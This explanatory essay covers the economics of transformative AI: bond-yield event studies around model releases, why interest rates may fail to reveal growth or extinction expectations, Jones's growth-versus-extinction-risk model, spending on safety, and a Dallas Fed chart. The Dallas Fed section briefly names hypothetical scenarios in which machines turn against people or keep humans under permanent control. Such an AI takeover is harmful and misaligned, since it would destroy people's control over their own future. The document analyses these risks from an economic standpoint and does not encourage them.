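In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026; first version July 2025), Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in interest rates instead of their level. They tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models.

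To test whether chance could explain this, they randomly moved the release dates within each year 5,000 times. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that chance would produce a result as extreme as the real one about 4 per cent of the time for the 15 trading days on either side of a release. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 per cent, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

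The fall in yields is surprising, because better AI should raise expected growth, which would normally push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, to check whether the releases had been disappointments. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress.

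Under the simple rule, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or less danger. With aversion at 2, the average release would have cut either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts in probability add up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start in 2022 with a yearly probability of at least 2.9 per cent. That is hard to believe when even Hubinger's estimate is nearer 1 per cent.

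To separate extinction from other causes, Andrews and Farboodi also compared bonds that pay a fixed sum with bonds whose payments are linked to inflation. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in extinction risk alone should not alter the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change around the releases for bonds with many years to run, although the result was only marginally significant. Changing fears of extinction are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

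In other models, yields can fall while growth rises. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In that model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less. The asset manager PIMCO similarly thinks that narrowly shared gains and an uncertain transition may lead people to save more as a precaution.

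*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests another explanation, which is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US government default, which did not move consistently around the releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed ones. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) used investment data instead, and argues that the enormous sums technology companies are spending on AI imply high expected growth, with a lot of uncertainty. The bond studies are decent evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but they cannot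 establish whether investors expect people to become richer, poorer or safer.

### Why prices could miss either outcome

Faster growth raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment for ageing, an extra dollar could stay as valuable as it is now. People would then still want to save, and explosive growth might not raise rates. The same would be true if people cared only about being richer than others.

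Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates because people save more in case things go badly. In one version of the rule, with a risk aversion of 1, the rate falls by half the variance of growth. If expected growth rose to 10 per cent but its standard deviation was 40 percentage points, uncertainty would lower the rate by 8 points and cancel the whole increase.

A ten-year rate reflects expectations for the whole ten years, so if investors expected growth to stay at 2 per cent for eight years and then jump to 10 per cent, the rate would rise by only about 1.6 points.

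Low interest rates are weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, because traders who correctly predict it may never profit. Normally a trader who spots something the market has missed can profit by waiting for events to prove it. A trader who predicts extinction makes money only if other traders come to agree while there is still time to spend it. If they don't, the trader loses money or a job for years before the extinction. People who fear extinction can still borrow and spend, but some may prefer to save in the hope of surviving or of paying for prevention.

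A large rise in interest rates would not show whether investors expected faster growth or extinction, either. With aversion at 1, a rise of 5 points could reflect 5 points more growth, a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction, or a mixture of the two. Share prices do little to distinguish these possibilities, because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise future profits but also make investors discount them more heavily. Ordinary causes, such as heavy government borrowing, can also raise rates.

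### Jones's trade-off

Market prices can at best show what investors expect, not how much risk is worth taking. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) addresses that second question with a simple model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI. If people survive, their consumption stays forever at the level it has reached.

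Jones starts from the value that Americans place on their own lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so it is worth about six years of consumption. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. At the start, the expected loss is 1 per cent of 6, or 0.06, and the gain is 0.10, so society goes ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption. They should stop when it reaches ten years of consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

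How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists usually describe this with a number, γ, which in the standard model equals the aversion in the interest-rate rule. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2 or 3, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a certain ceiling.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
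|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 1, the optimal choice in the model is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Raising γ to 2 lowers the acceptable risk to 4 per cent. If γ stays at 1 but the yearly risk doubles to 2 per cent, society should not use the AI at all, because the expected loss at the outset is 0.12, more than the gain of 0.10.

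If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk of extinction. On the scale that matches Jones's figures, a person's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Well-being is therefore 6 now and could never exceed 7, so a society offered infinite consumption at once should refuse if the chance of extinction is above one in seven. If γ is 3, the limit is one in thirteen. Jones concludes that a singularity in consumption does little to change the cautious answer.

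These figures are not a recommendation about real AI. Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up", and he chose 10 per cent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The model is useful because it shows how strongly its results depend on γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise found its results extremely sensitive to people's aversion to risk.

### Longer lives and spending on safety

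Jones found one large exception to the cautious answer, which applies if AI also reduces deaths from disease and ageing. People would then be weighing a risk to their lives against the chance to live longer, and extra years of life lose value much more slowly than extra consumption as people get richer.

Suppose that someone with 40 years left to live could have 80 instead, at the same level of consumption. A person who valued every year equally and cared about nobody else should accept any risk of immediate death below 50 per cent, whatever γ is. Jones similarly concludes from his fuller model that lower mortality could make large existential risks acceptable. The argument depends on AI slowing ageing, which no treatment has yet done in a human trial.

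In later work cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk. He used the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison, along with the value people place on their own safety. Americans typically behave as if avoiding one death were worth about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption.

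That is the most a person should pay, and only if the spending removed the whole risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $10,000 per person. Nobody knows how much safety research reduces the risk, so Jones ran his model many times with different values for the danger and for the effectiveness of spending. He concluded that even people who cared only about themselves would want to spend more on AI safety than society does now. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches the same conclusion, even when γ is 1.

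### Two lines on a Dallas Fed chart

In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, in which Wynne and Derr charted a singularity and human extinction as paths for income. The chart plots American output per head from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050. One line continues the historical growth of about 1.9 per cent a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which leaves people a few thousand dollars better off in 2050. Wynne and Derr considered this small increase more reasonable than the singularity or extinction scenarios.

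The other two lines attracted the attention. In a "benign" singularity, machines learn to produce everything and output per head rises sharply. In the other, machines turn against people and it falls to zero. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, remarked that central banks rarely model human extinction. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that no model or statistical analysis supports either line.

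Richey is right about the lines, but Wynne and Derr did not present them as forecasts. They called both scenarios hypothetical, saw little evidence for giving either much weight, and said the views were their own and not the bank's. The chart therefore does not show that the Federal Reserve expects a singularity or extinction, and it gives no probability for either.

Output per head is also a poor measure for extinction, because it is undefined when there are no people. The chart treats extinction as one form of singularity, so it leaves out extinction without a singularity. It also leaves out a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, where income per head might even be high.

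### Future people, consent and safer growth

Jones's simple model includes future generations, but it assumes that a society that gives up AI never gets any richer. Even without AI, ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would raise consumption 55-fold in about 200 years. AI would bring that wealth sooner, but extinction would deprive every later generation of it. Someone who cares about all those generations equally should therefore accept much less risk than the one in three the model allows when γ is 1. The same objection applies to longer lives, which slower medical research might eventually provide without the risk of extinction.

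The model also treats society as a single person, although people would disagree about whether to take the risk. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average income and 13 to someone with twice the average. Given 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, only the poorer person would want to use the AI. Both would die if it caused extinction, as would children and people in countries that had no say in the decision. The poorer person might not receive the gains if most of them went to shareholders, as in Maresca's model.

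Safety research can make more growth worth having by reducing the risk attached to each year of it. In Jones's model with γ at 1, lowering the yearly risk from 2 to 1 per cent changes the best choice from not using AI to using it for 40 years. But a safer technology might not reduce the total risk, because people would use it for longer. With γ at 2, lowering the yearly risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent extends the best period of use from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk rises from about 4 to 5 per cent.

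A society could also delay the most dangerous systems while it learned how to make them safe. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added the option of a pause to Jones's framework. According to a correction published in August 2025, a programming error had hidden some cases in which pausing is the best choice. Whether a real pause would help depends on how much safety research people did during it and whether every developer capable of building such systems took part.
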